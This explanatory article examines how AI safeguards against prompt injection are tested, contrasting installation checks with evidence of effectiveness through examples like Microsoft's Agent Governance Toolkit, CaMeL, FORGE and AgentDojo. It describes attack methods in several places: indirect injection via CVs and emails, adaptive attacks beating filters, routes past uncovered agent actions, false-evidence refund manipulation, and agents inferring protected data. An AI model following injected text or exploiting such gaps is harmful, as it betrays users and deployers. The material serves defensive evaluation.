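# Installation Tests and Evidence of Effectiveness in AI Safeguard Claims

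## What is the difference between a safeguard that is installed and one that works?

An AI safeguard is any measure for keeping people from misusing or hijacking an AI system. Some of the test results that developers and vendors use to back their safeguards show that the safeguard is in place and runs when called, while others show that it stops people trying to get past it. Readers easily confuse the two, since either can appear in a report as "all tests passed". The antivirus industry had the same confusion much earlier, over a small file that scanners have flagged since the 1990s.

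The EICAR test file is a string of 68 printable characters. Members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, wrote it for the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR). According to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a paper from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), the string was originally meant for helpdesk operators to read over the telephone to customers who wanted to know whether their antivirus program was working. The file contains no virus code and, when run, only prints a line with its own name. Mainstream products still flag it under an industry-wide agreement that AMTSO describes on its website.

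EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* offers the file to antivirus users who want to check that they have deployed their software correctly, rehearse their response to an infection, or show colleagues what an alert looks like. Using a live virus for this would be like setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector. Vendors are responsible for testing their software against real viruses in a secure laboratory before every release.

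A scanner can pass the EICAR test by checking only that a file begins with the exact 68-character string, is no longer than 128 characters, and has only blank space after the string. A program that did nothing else would pass and miss every real virus. AMTSO therefore calls the file an installation check, which shows that a scanner is installed and "awake" but not that it detects any real virus. The paper adds that detecting the file does not by itself prove that a scanner is configured properly, although AMTSO's own website describes the file as a way to verify that detection is configured correctly. Missing the file does not prove that a scanner is weak either, because products are not required to recognise it. Some testers still used it to compare products. A worm once appeared that began with the EICAR string, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file.

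### Models, agents and the attacks on them

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and then repeats the step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent in its glossary as a system that can use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. The model's text leads to action through a tool call, in which the model only writes the name of a function and its details in an agreed format (send this text to this address), and an ordinary program carries out the request.

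The text that a model receives is its prompt, which usually mixes sources and may include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email from a stranger. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this mixture is dangerous because the model does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data. Databases once had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation to enforce, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness.

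Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in content the system reads, such as a web page or an email. In David C's example of indirect injection, a job applicant who never uses the recruiter's AI system hides a line in a CV telling it to approve the application.

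A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, and the damage is more personal, such as leaked data, altered files or emails the user never authorised. The distinction is less clear when the attacker is also the user, and some attacks fit both descriptions.

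### Five families of safeguard

The easiest safeguards to add are changes to the prompt. A developer can mark off untrusted text with special symbols, repeat the user's request after that text to keep the model on task, or tell the model to ignore commands inside emails. A developer can also change the model itself by training it on examples of attacks paired with the desired response, in the hope that it will also respond well to attacks that weren't in the training examples.

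A filter sits outside the model, inspects its inputs or outputs, and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. Many filters are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Some instead ask a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treat a failure to repeat it as a sign that the text has taken control of the model. Nasr and colleagues put defences that depend on such secrets in a separate class, but these defences do the same job as filters.

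A policy engine, such as the one in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. A rule might forbid payments above a certain sum without a person's approval. The engine checks only the proposed action, so it does not need to recognise an attack.

Structural defences use ordinary program code to limit what the system can do, regardless of what the model has accepted. David C relays a simple version from the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing text from some party should hold only that party's privileges. A stranger has no right to send mail from a company's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not have access to the sending tool either. An attacker may still fool the model, but gains little by it. Structural defences overlap with policy engines, and a strict enough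 rule can have the same effect. In practice, a structural defence makes the call impossible, so it doesn't depend on judging every call correctly, as a policy engine does.

Prompt instructions, training and most filters work only if a trained model behaves well when it processes text written by an attacker. Policy engines and structural defences rely instead on code, which can be wrong or badly connected but does not respond to persuasion.

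### Plumbing tests and efficacy evidence

A plumbing test shows that a safeguard is connected and responds to a known trigger, but not whether it stops attacks chosen to avoid it. The term is informal and does not appear in standards, but software engineering has two established terms for related tests.

The standard definition of integration testing, given in imbus' *component integration testing*, a glossary entry from a software-testing company, is testing of the "interfaces and interactions between integrated components". An integration suite is a collection of such tests that run automatically. For a filter, the suite might confirm that text reaches it, that its verdict reaches the agent, and that the agent halts when the verdict is "unsafe".

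Conformance testing, the other related method, compares an implementation with its specification. *Conformance Testing*, a guide by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the method as falsification. Testers feed in valid and invalid inputs and compare the outputs with a list of expected results. An error proves that the product does not conform, but finding no errors does not prove that it does. A larger and more varied set of inputs justifies more confidence. The guide also states that conformance testing cannot establish that one product is better than another. A safeguard's specification may also be too weak. If it requires a filter to block one particular phrase, a filter that blocks only that phrase conforms.

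Efficacy evidence is evidence that a safeguard reduces the success of attackers who are trying to defeat it. Unlike an installation test, it requires someone to seriously try to defeat the safeguard, and it requires measuring how often the same attacks succeed with the safeguard switched off (the undefended baseline).

### Attack success rate and threat model

The usual measure of whether a safeguard works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. This rate depends on the system, but also on which attacks the testers used, how many tries they allowed, and who decided what counted as a success.

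The number of tries matters because published rates often count goals and not individual attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a goal commonly goes down as reached if any one of many attempts reaches it. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

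Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although no single try has become more effective. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each without a jailbreak. Their stricter automated judge found at least one successful response for half of the requests. A tester who sent one of those requests once and recorded a refusal would have missed that it could succeed on another try.

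The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

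A judge evaluating an agent needs to look at its actions as well as its words. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, warns that an agent can give a safe final answer even though an attacker has already compromised its tool use. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment, avoids this problem by using ordinary code to inspect the simulated world after each run, for instance to see whether the agent sent an email.

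An attack success rate also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. Chouldechova and colleagues build theirs from the criteria for success, the range of goals and the conditions of the attack. One of those conditions is access, for which Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker may see all of a model's inner workings, only its outputs with their numerical scores, or only the final text. The same filter can look strong against someone who gets one attempt and weak against someone who bought a copy and practised on it. Without a threat model, readers can't tell which kind of attacker a reported rate applies to.

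### Five meanings of "our system is protected"

David C advises buyers to be wary of claims that a product can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. A broader statement such as "our system is protected" is even harder to assess, because it can mean at least five different things, each of which needs its own kind of test.

| What the statement may mean | Test that bears on it |
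|---|---|
| 1. The safeguard is present | Installation check with a known trigger |
| 2. Every relevant action reaches it | List of everything the agent can do, with a trial call traced through each route |
| 3. It responds to known attacks | Static benchmark: a set of attacks fixed in advance |
| 4. It holds against attackers who adapt | Adaptive attack: testers study the defence and revise their attacks |
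| 5. It reduces harm in use | Comparison with the undefended baseline, and records from deployment |

A hypothetical company has an email assistant with tools to read messages, open attachments, send messages and create calendar invitations. The company buys a filter to catch injected instructions. An administrator emails the assistant the vendor's harmless test phrase, the filter quarantines the message, and an entry appears in the log. The claim that the filter is installed is therefore true.

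The developer, however, connected the filter only to the tools for reading and sending messages, so it never checks text inside attachments or in invitations to outside addresses. Action coverage, the share of the agent's possible actions that pass through the safeguard, is two out of four. The administrator would not discover this gap by emailing the test phrase again, because those messages would pass through tools the filter already covers. Similarly, EICAR offers copies of its test file inside one and two layers of compressed archive so that users can find out whether a scanner looks there.

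If the developer connects the other two tools, coverage is complete and the second claim is true. The filter may still recognise little beyond the vendor's test phrase, perhaps because someone set its threshold too high to avoid false alarms. A static benchmark such as *AgentDojo* would expose the problem. *AgentDojo* launched with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. One of AgentDojo's domains is an office workspace with email, calendar and file storage, which is close to what the invented assistant handles.

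The vendor then retrains the filter until it blocks every attack in the benchmark, which makes the third claim true. But an attacker whose first message fails can reword it and try again. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Trained filters look for more than fixed phrases, but they are also trained on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences, including filters, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time once they adapted their attacks. Only testers who keep revising their attacks in response to the filter can provide evidence for the fourth claim.

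Even if the filter also passes that test, with determined testers who have full knowledge of it reaching 2 of their 100 goals, the fifth claim may still be false. The underlying model might already ignore most injected instructions, in which case the same testers might have reached only 3 goals with the filter off. *SoK* reports that modern models resist many attacks unaided, and that additional defences may bring only marginal gains, along with more refusals of legitimate requests. If the company's filter also holds back genuine customer emails, employees may start pasting them into another chatbot that has no filter, which could leave the company worse off than before.

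The fifth claim can also be true when the fourth is false. Most of the hostile email that reaches the company may come from people who copy old attacks and move on when they fail. A filter that any skilled attacker could beat would still stop those emails, and Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. The size of that value depends on who is writing to the company, and no laboratory test of the filter can establish that.

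## What does a passing integration suite prove?

A developer can test a policy engine with a few lines of code. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to using Microsoft's toolkit of the same name with a framework for building agents, includes a short policy that lets an agent search and read files but not delete them. To test it, the developer loads the policy and writes a script that sends a request to delete a file. The test doesn't need a language model because the script can send the request itself.

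The script then makes assertions, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass. It asserts that the engine refused the request and that the refusal appears in the log. A careful developer also asserts that the file still exists, because the log contains only what the safeguard itself recorded. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit's log records what an agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. The script should also send a search request and assert that it goes through, because otherwise an engine that refused every request would pass.

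To test a filter, the developer sends it a known bad string in place of a forbidden request, such as a stock phrase telling a model to ignore its instructions. The filter should block this string, just as a virus scanner should flag the EICAR file. An integration suite can contain thousands of such tests, and developers usually rerun it whenever they change the code.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
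|---|---|---|
| Request a forbidden action | The engine is present and this rule is active | Whether the rules forbid the right things |
| Record the order of events | The check runs before the action | Whether other actions skip the check |
| Make the engine crash | The system refuses actions when the safeguard fails | What an attacker can do while the safeguard is working |
| Send a known bad string | The filter recognises that string | Whether it recognises a reworded version |
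| Rerun the suite after an update | The update did not break the tested behaviour | Any behaviour that has no test |

The crash test matters because a broken safeguard can either let everything through (fail open) or refuse everything (fail closed). Microsoft says its toolkit fails closed if an error occurs during policy evaluation. But if nobody has loaded a policy, the engine allows every action by default. A developer could install the toolkit, forget the policy files and still see the status "governed" on the dashboard. Microsoft credits an outside red-team analysis by Periculo with identifying this risk.

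Sending one forbidden request to the deployed system would reveal that the policy is missing. The same request would not reveal this in the vendor's test environment, where the policy files are present. A vendor's suite is therefore evidence about the vendor's code, and each customer still has to test their own installation.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the toolkit, which includes the policy engine, as open-source software in April 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes it as the first toolkit "to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". It also reports more than 9,500 tests and continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program many random or malformed inputs to see whether any break it. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, gives a later count of more than 13,000 tests for version 3.7.0. The toolkit's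 seven packages also cover functions such as agent identity, encryption and reliability, so neither total counts only tests of the policy engine.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) as an online community led by a nonprofit foundation. In December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten main risks of AI agents. An attacker might change an agent's goal, misuse its tools, abuse its identity or privileges, tamper with the components it depends on, make it run unexpected code, or poison its memory. The list also includes insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to the next, people's misplaced trust in agents, and "rogue" agents that operate outside their intended scope.

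The list is a taxonomy, and a vendor maps a product to it by naming a feature that should counter each risk. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, a compliance page last updated in March 2026, marks all ten risks "Covered". Microsoft has made similar mappings to other frameworks. In its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, the highest grade, "Fully Addressed", requires production-ready code with tests and documentation, so a feature can earn it before anyone has tried to defeat that feature. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) carries a disclaimer that it is an internal self-assessment and not a certification or third-party audit. A buyer skimming a column of ticks could miss that distinction.

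The first risk on the compliance page is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes an agent's objectives through indirect prompt injection or poisoned inputs. Microsoft illustrates the toolkit's protection with a short code example that sets up a read-only policy for an agent and then requests the deletion of a production database. The engine blocks the request, and a comment in the code reads "goal hijack prevented".

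In the example, the code sends a forbidden request directly to the engine, with no model, injected text or change of goal, so no agent is hijacked. The engine would refuse the same request from an agent that had not been hijacked but had made a mistake. The refusal is still useful because it would also prevent a hijacked agent under this policy from deleting the database through the engine. But an attacker who controlled the agent could direct it towards actions that the policy permits.

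Microsoft describes this gap in a spring 2026 version of its limitations page. The toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or recognize when individually allowed actions add up to a harmful sequence. If the policy lets an agent read a database and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent could read the customer list and post it to a public channel. Microsoft suggests adding a separate filter for the model, blocking sensitive patterns in outputs, and limiting the number of tool calls. It was also developing policies that would evaluate whole sequences of actions.

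The two pages are compatible only if "Covered" means that the engine can limit what a hijacked agent does, since it does not notice the hijacking. The announcement attributes protection against goal hijacking to a "semantic intent classifier", whereas the compliance page relies on policy rules. A classifier has to judge what an agent is trying to do, and an attacker might fool it. The database example tests only a rule, so it provides no evidence about the classifier.

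Microsoft has continued to develop the toolkit, so later versions may behave differently. One new module is the Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft describes as a portable format for stating where, when and how a system enforces its policies.

Microsoft has also run a test that comes closer to efficacy evidence than a pass count does, because it includes a comparison. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, a blog post from another vendor, reports an internal red-team evaluation with scenarios mapped to the OWASP list. Agents with only written safety instructions violated policy 26.67% of the time, compared with 0% for agents under the toolkit. However, the test measures policy violations, which an engine that reliably enforces the policy should reduce to zero. Posting the customer list to Slack would presumably not count as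 a violation if the policy allowed both steps.

### Test results with accurate labels

Microsoft makes a narrower claim in its developer documentation. According to *AGT Conformance*, an implementation conforms if it intercepts actions before they run, evaluates them against policy, enforces the decision and keeps records that reveal tampering. Nine test files check this, one for each formal specification. Passing them is good evidence of conformance, but the definition of conformance does not mention attackers.

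*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports similar tests of Rel(AI)Build, a system that checks the configuration files that set coding agents' behavior and tool permissions. The system caught all ten cases of tampering, all 15 agent definitions with tool requests above their permission level, and all 20 commands or file paths that matched a blocklist. Madatha writes that the results "carry no information about field effectiveness", because they show hand-written detectors matching inputs constructed to match.

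One of Madatha's other mechanisms illustrates how much a detector can miss while working exactly as specified. It compares the set of words in an agent's instructions with the set in an approved version, partly to catch attackers who insert a few critical words. If someone adds *k* new words to instructions containing *n* different words, the similarity score is

*n* / (*n* + *k*)

The detector treats a score of 0.80 or more as low risk. Adding one word to a set of 100 gives a score of 0.99, and adding ten to a set of 50 still gives 0.83. A test with a heavily rewritten file would pass, but the detector would miss an attack that inserted one short instruction. Madatha gives these figures and concludes that the detector suits larger changes.

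#### Breaking the safeguard on purpose

A suite's pass rate also depends on how sensitive its tests are. Developers can check this by removing or damaging part of the safeguard and seeing whether any test fails. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, did this for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Liu built two independent systems to enforce the same security rules and tested each against 18 scripted violations, such as using someone else's permission or reusing an old approval. Both systems blocked all 18 violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. With no enforcement, all 18 violations succeeded.

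Liu then removed 16 checks from one of the systems, one at a time, and reran everything. Without the check that matches each action to a permission, six violations succeeded. But seven of the 16 removals let no violation through. One of these seven only switched off the audit log. For each of the other six, a narrower test that Liu wrote to isolate the check gave a different result without it. For example, without the approval check, the system carried out a write that nobody had approved. Anyone who looked only for successful violations among the original 18 would have missed all six of these removals.

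Liu also does not count a timeout, crash or failed setup as a blocked attack. In one comparison, a system that declined every approval request blocked 14 violations and let three succeed. The remaining case was an attempt to reuse an approval, but the system had declined the legitimate request that should have used it first, so there was nothing to reuse. Liu recorded this case as inconclusive, though many simpler test scripts would record it as a success for the safeguard because no violation occurred.

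In experiments with real MCP servers, Liu found the same gap that Microsoft describes. When an agent had permission to read a secret and to write to a particular file or web address, both systems let it copy the secret there, as it could have done without them. A stricter setup gave the agent a handle, a reference it could pass on without reading the secret. This prevented the copying without blocking unrelated work, but it did not help if the agent already knew the secret or if someone had mislabelled it.

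#### Separating conformance from effectiveness

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest distinction between the two kinds of evidence, stating that conformance tests and benchmarks "answer different questions". The paper's safeguard sits between an agent and the services the agent uses. It can refuse or narrow a request, or remove records or fields from the reply before the model sees them.

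The benchmark could start only after the code had passed a conformance gate covering 25 requirements across a grid of 352 cells. Millstone and colleagues also used mutation testing, in which developers plant errors in the code to check whether the tests detect them. The tests caught all 23 planted errors that changed the safeguard's behaviour. Two others had no effect on any cell in the grid.

The benchmark had 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace systems for tracking requests. Four models attempted the tasks with six data-handling rules in their prompts, both with and without the safeguard. A run failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

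| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Task completed usefully and safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Many tasks were variations on the same scenario. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each group of related tasks equally, the safeguard reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Fewer tasks were fulfilled with the safeguard, partly because the policy was supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for outside approval. Only five were supposed to pass through unchanged, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the safeguard would disrupt ordinary work.

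On 20 of the tasks, another model played the attacker and could change its approach after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a security failure in 74.9% of completed runs without the safeguard and 0.9% with it. The attacker did not know the policy or how the safeguard worked, and it did not probe the software connections for flaws. The result is therefore evidence that the safeguard works against a persistent attacker, but not that it works against one who has studied it.

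The conformance tests and the benchmark had different gaps. Two of the safeguard's operations, removing a field from a request and limiting a number in it, worked in synthetic tests, but no request could trigger them under the released software's settings. A defect in the simulated services, on a path the conformance tests did not cover, affected 116 benchmark runs, in some cases by widening a search that the policy had narrowed. Excluding those runs hardly changed the estimated reduction in failures, which was 40.5 points without them.

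The benchmark also revealed leaks that broke no rule. In four runs, the agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the usual format of the company's addresses. In another run, it repeatedly searched a hidden email field and used the number of matching records to learn what the field contained. The safeguard met its specification in these runs, so a conformance test would not have detected the leaks.

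### Action coverage

A safeguard can only judge an action that reaches it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure action coverage without relying on the safeguard's own records. It identifies 15 paths by which an agent's decision can have an effect, such as calling a tool on a remote server, running a program on the same machine, opening a network connection directly, or scheduling a job for later.

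They then worked out which paths a safeguard could check from different positions. A gateway sits between the agent and its tool servers. The harness is the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, and it often has its own permission system. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files and networks.

| Position of the safeguard | Paths it always checks, out of 15 |
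|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls over HTTP, the web's standard protocol | 1 |
| Gateway that also handles local tool calls | 3 |
| Harness permission system | 5 |
| Harness permission system and HTTP gateway | 5 |
| Kernel | 13 |

The table leaves out paths whose coverage depends on how a company sets up its system. Five of the 15 paths are not covered from any position outside the kernel, so adding a gateway to a harness permission system does not close them. Monitoring from the kernel captures much more activity but less of its context. It can show that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call or user request led to it.

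To check this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions, which used only four of the 15 paths. No model was involved, so every run attempted the same actions. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the safeguard's. They counted an action as checked if it reached the safeguard, prevented if something else, such as a block on network access, stopped it, and bypassed if it took effect without a check.

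Microsoft's toolkit served as the gateway in several of these runs. On its own, it checked only the tool calls sent over HTTP. The toolkit and the harness's permission system together checked all seven tool calls in the set, but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials without going through a tool call. These actions never reached the toolkit, so thousands more tests of its policy engine would not have changed the result.

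ActPlane, a kernel-level safeguard, also checked seven of the 15 actions, though its position would allow it to check many more. It missed all seven tool calls and one type of network message. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining safeguards at different levels. Judging by their separate runs, ActPlane and the harness permission system would together have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

These fractions describe the researchers' set of actions, not an agent's everyday behaviour. They also measure only coverage, and Toyoda and colleagues point out that a "checked" action may still go ahead because of a bad policy or a wrong decision.

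#### How coverage limits detection

A simple example shows how coverage and detection combine. Suppose 95% of an agent's possible actions pass through a safeguard, which stops 99% of the attacks that reach it. If attackers choose among the actions at random, the share of attacks it stops is

0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405

or about 94%. Even perfect detection would raise this only to 95%.

An attacker who knows which actions make up the uncovered 5% has no reason to choose at random. If one of those actions serves the attacker's purpose, the safeguard stops none of the attacks that use it, whatever its detection rate on the actions it covers.

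Attackers who do not know where the gap is may still find it by trying. In this example, each randomly placed attempt has about a 6% chance of getting past the safeguard. If the attempts are independent, 12 of them have a better than even chance of producing at least one success, and 50 have about a 95% chance.

The percentage also gives every action equal weight. An uncovered action that only recolours a calendar entry may not matter, while one that sends files to outside addresses could matter more than everything the safeguard does cover. A buyer needs to know which actions are uncovered, as well as how many, to judge the risk.

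### Why plumbing tests are necessary

If a safeguard is disconnected or has no policy loaded, its detection rate in a laboratory is not evidence of the protection it gives. An integration test can find such a fault in seconds. An attack benchmark might miss it, because the underlying model may refuse many of the attacks by itself, and testers could credit those refusals to a filter that never received any text.

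Toyoda and colleagues guard against this kind of error by starting each measurement with a plumbing test. Their software sends an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the safeguard refuses it and the refusal appears in the records. Without this step, a safeguard that was still starting up could appear to have gaps in its coverage.

Integration tests need repeating because an update can disconnect a safeguard that worked the day before, and a newly added tool may bypass it. They provide the strongest evidence for defences that work by making an action impossible rather than by recognising an attack.

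## When is correct installation itself evidence of protection?

Suppose a company worries that a stranger's email could make its AI assistant send mail, so it removes the assistant's sending tool. An administrator then lists the tools the assistant can call and confirms that none of them sends mail. This installation test involves no attack, but it is better evidence of protection than thousands of failed attacks, because no email can make the assistant use a tool it does not have.

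Cases like this count against a sharp distinction between plumbing tests and efficacy evidence. A buyer who knows only that a filter is installed knows little about how well it works. With a structural defence, which does not depend on what the model believes, showing that it is in place might go most of the way to showing that it works. The argument has four premises:

1. The rule excludes the harm.
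2. Every path to the harm passes through the rule.
3. The agent cannot alter the rule.
4. The labels or permissions that the rule relies on are right.

If all four conditions are true, the harm cannot happen, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. The company can easily check them for its email assistant. But if the assistant can also run code, it could write a program that sends mail without the tool, so not every path would pass through the rule.

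*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) turns a version of this argument into a formal guarantee. Its system, FORGE, records an agent's messages, tool calls and results, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks an email if it goes to an outside address and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

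FORGE guarantees that no action runs if the policy denies it, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and its records are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy expresses what the user intends and does not let the agent change it. The guarantee does not depend on the model resisting an attack.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a leading structural defence against prompt injection. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent between two models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. Going by the accounts in Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

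1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes in a variable whose contents the planning model never receives.
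3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so all it can do is return a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs security policies, which are small functions that check the tags and allow or refuse the call.

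If an attacker hides in the notes an instruction to forward them to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it cannot send anything. The planning model chose the actions without reading the instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term control-flow integrity to mean that the agent can make only the tool calls in its plan, and that the plan depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and file it otherwise, a forged due date could trigger the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds the condition that the quarantined model must not determine any part of the control flow.

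Control-flow integrity does not protect the content of the data. The hidden instruction could make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the agent would then send to the colleague as planned. CaMeL's policies can limit such damage, for instance by blocking the agent from sending a confidential document to an address that came from an untrusted email. But someone has to write those policies, and they may be wrong or missing.

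The policies also make the agent less useful. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites figures showing that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A customer might therefore install CaMeL with the policies off, and it would then protect the plan but not the data.

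### Whether the rule excludes the harm

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. They ran all 949 attack cases five times, for 4,745 attacked runs under each policy. Without a defence, 25.2% of the attacks succeeded. With a provenance policy, which checks where the details of each action came from, 1.7% succeeded. With a stricter information-flow policy, which blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content, 1.5% succeeded.

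Palumbo and colleagues then inspected the remaining successes by hand and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the recorded success | Provenance policy | Information-flow policy |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE blocked the action, but AgentDojo counted the attempt | 40 | 23 |
| The attack changed only the agent's answer | 36 | 46 |
| The policy allowed the harmful action | 3 | 0 |
| A software error counted as a success | 1 | 0 |
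| Total | 80 | 69 |

The blocked attempts all came from one attack on a simulated Slack workspace. AgentDojo scores this attack by the calls the agent tries to make. FORGE blocked all of them, so the attacker gained nothing.

The attacks on the agent's answer succeeded by AgentDojo's measure. They aimed to make a travel assistant recommend a particular hotel, which requires no tool call, so FORGE had no action to check. AgentDojo checks only whether the answer contains the hotel's name, which could overcount successes, but the agent explicitly recommended the hotel in all three runs that Palumbo and colleagues sampled under the provenance policy.

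The three policy gaps involved a hotel booking. The attacker wanted the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris for 1 to 5 May. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, with a price limit and the highest rating, but the policy did not check price or rating, so it allowed the booking. FORGE enforced its policy correctly in these runs, so no installation test would have found the missing checks.

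A stricter policy can close such gaps, but it also blocks more legitimate work. Without attacks, the agent completed 79.0% of its tasks with no defence, 57.3% under the provenance policy and 32.2% under the information-flow policy.

Checking a policy against past decisions can also miss mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's customer-service rules into Datalog five times. Each translation agreed with a model judge on every decision recorded during development. On three new tasks, two translations did as well as a handwritten policy, but the worst completed only 10 of 15 trials because it blocked legitimate cancellations. The recorded decisions included three cancellations, and the judge had found that all three broke the rules, so a policy that refused every cancellation would also have agreed with the judge on those.

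#### Harm within a permitted action

An attacker may not need the agent to do anything outside its task. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, describe an agent settling a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer cites a false policy in evidence to justify $1,074.99. If the agent believes the buyer, it calls the refund tool it would have called anyway, but with the larger amount.

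Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases of this kind and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% of the time with a defence that checks each call against a policy written by a language model. The policy could exclude unnecessary tools, but these attacks used tools the task required.

### An output filter with no recorded leaks

The gap between a rule and the harm it should prevent also affects a result that seems to strongly favour structural defences. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared nine defence configurations under more than 20,000 attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They placed three secrets (an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code) in a chatbot's system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety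 filters off.

The attacker was another system running on Gemini. It sent ten attacks per round, scored the responses, and rewrote the five best attacks for the next round. Leak scores ran from 0 to 1, and each exposed secret added 0.30. In the longer trials, Deep and colleagues stopped when a score reached 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | First score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
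| Screening of the user's input | Round 39 |
| Written security rules | Round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of the defences together | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

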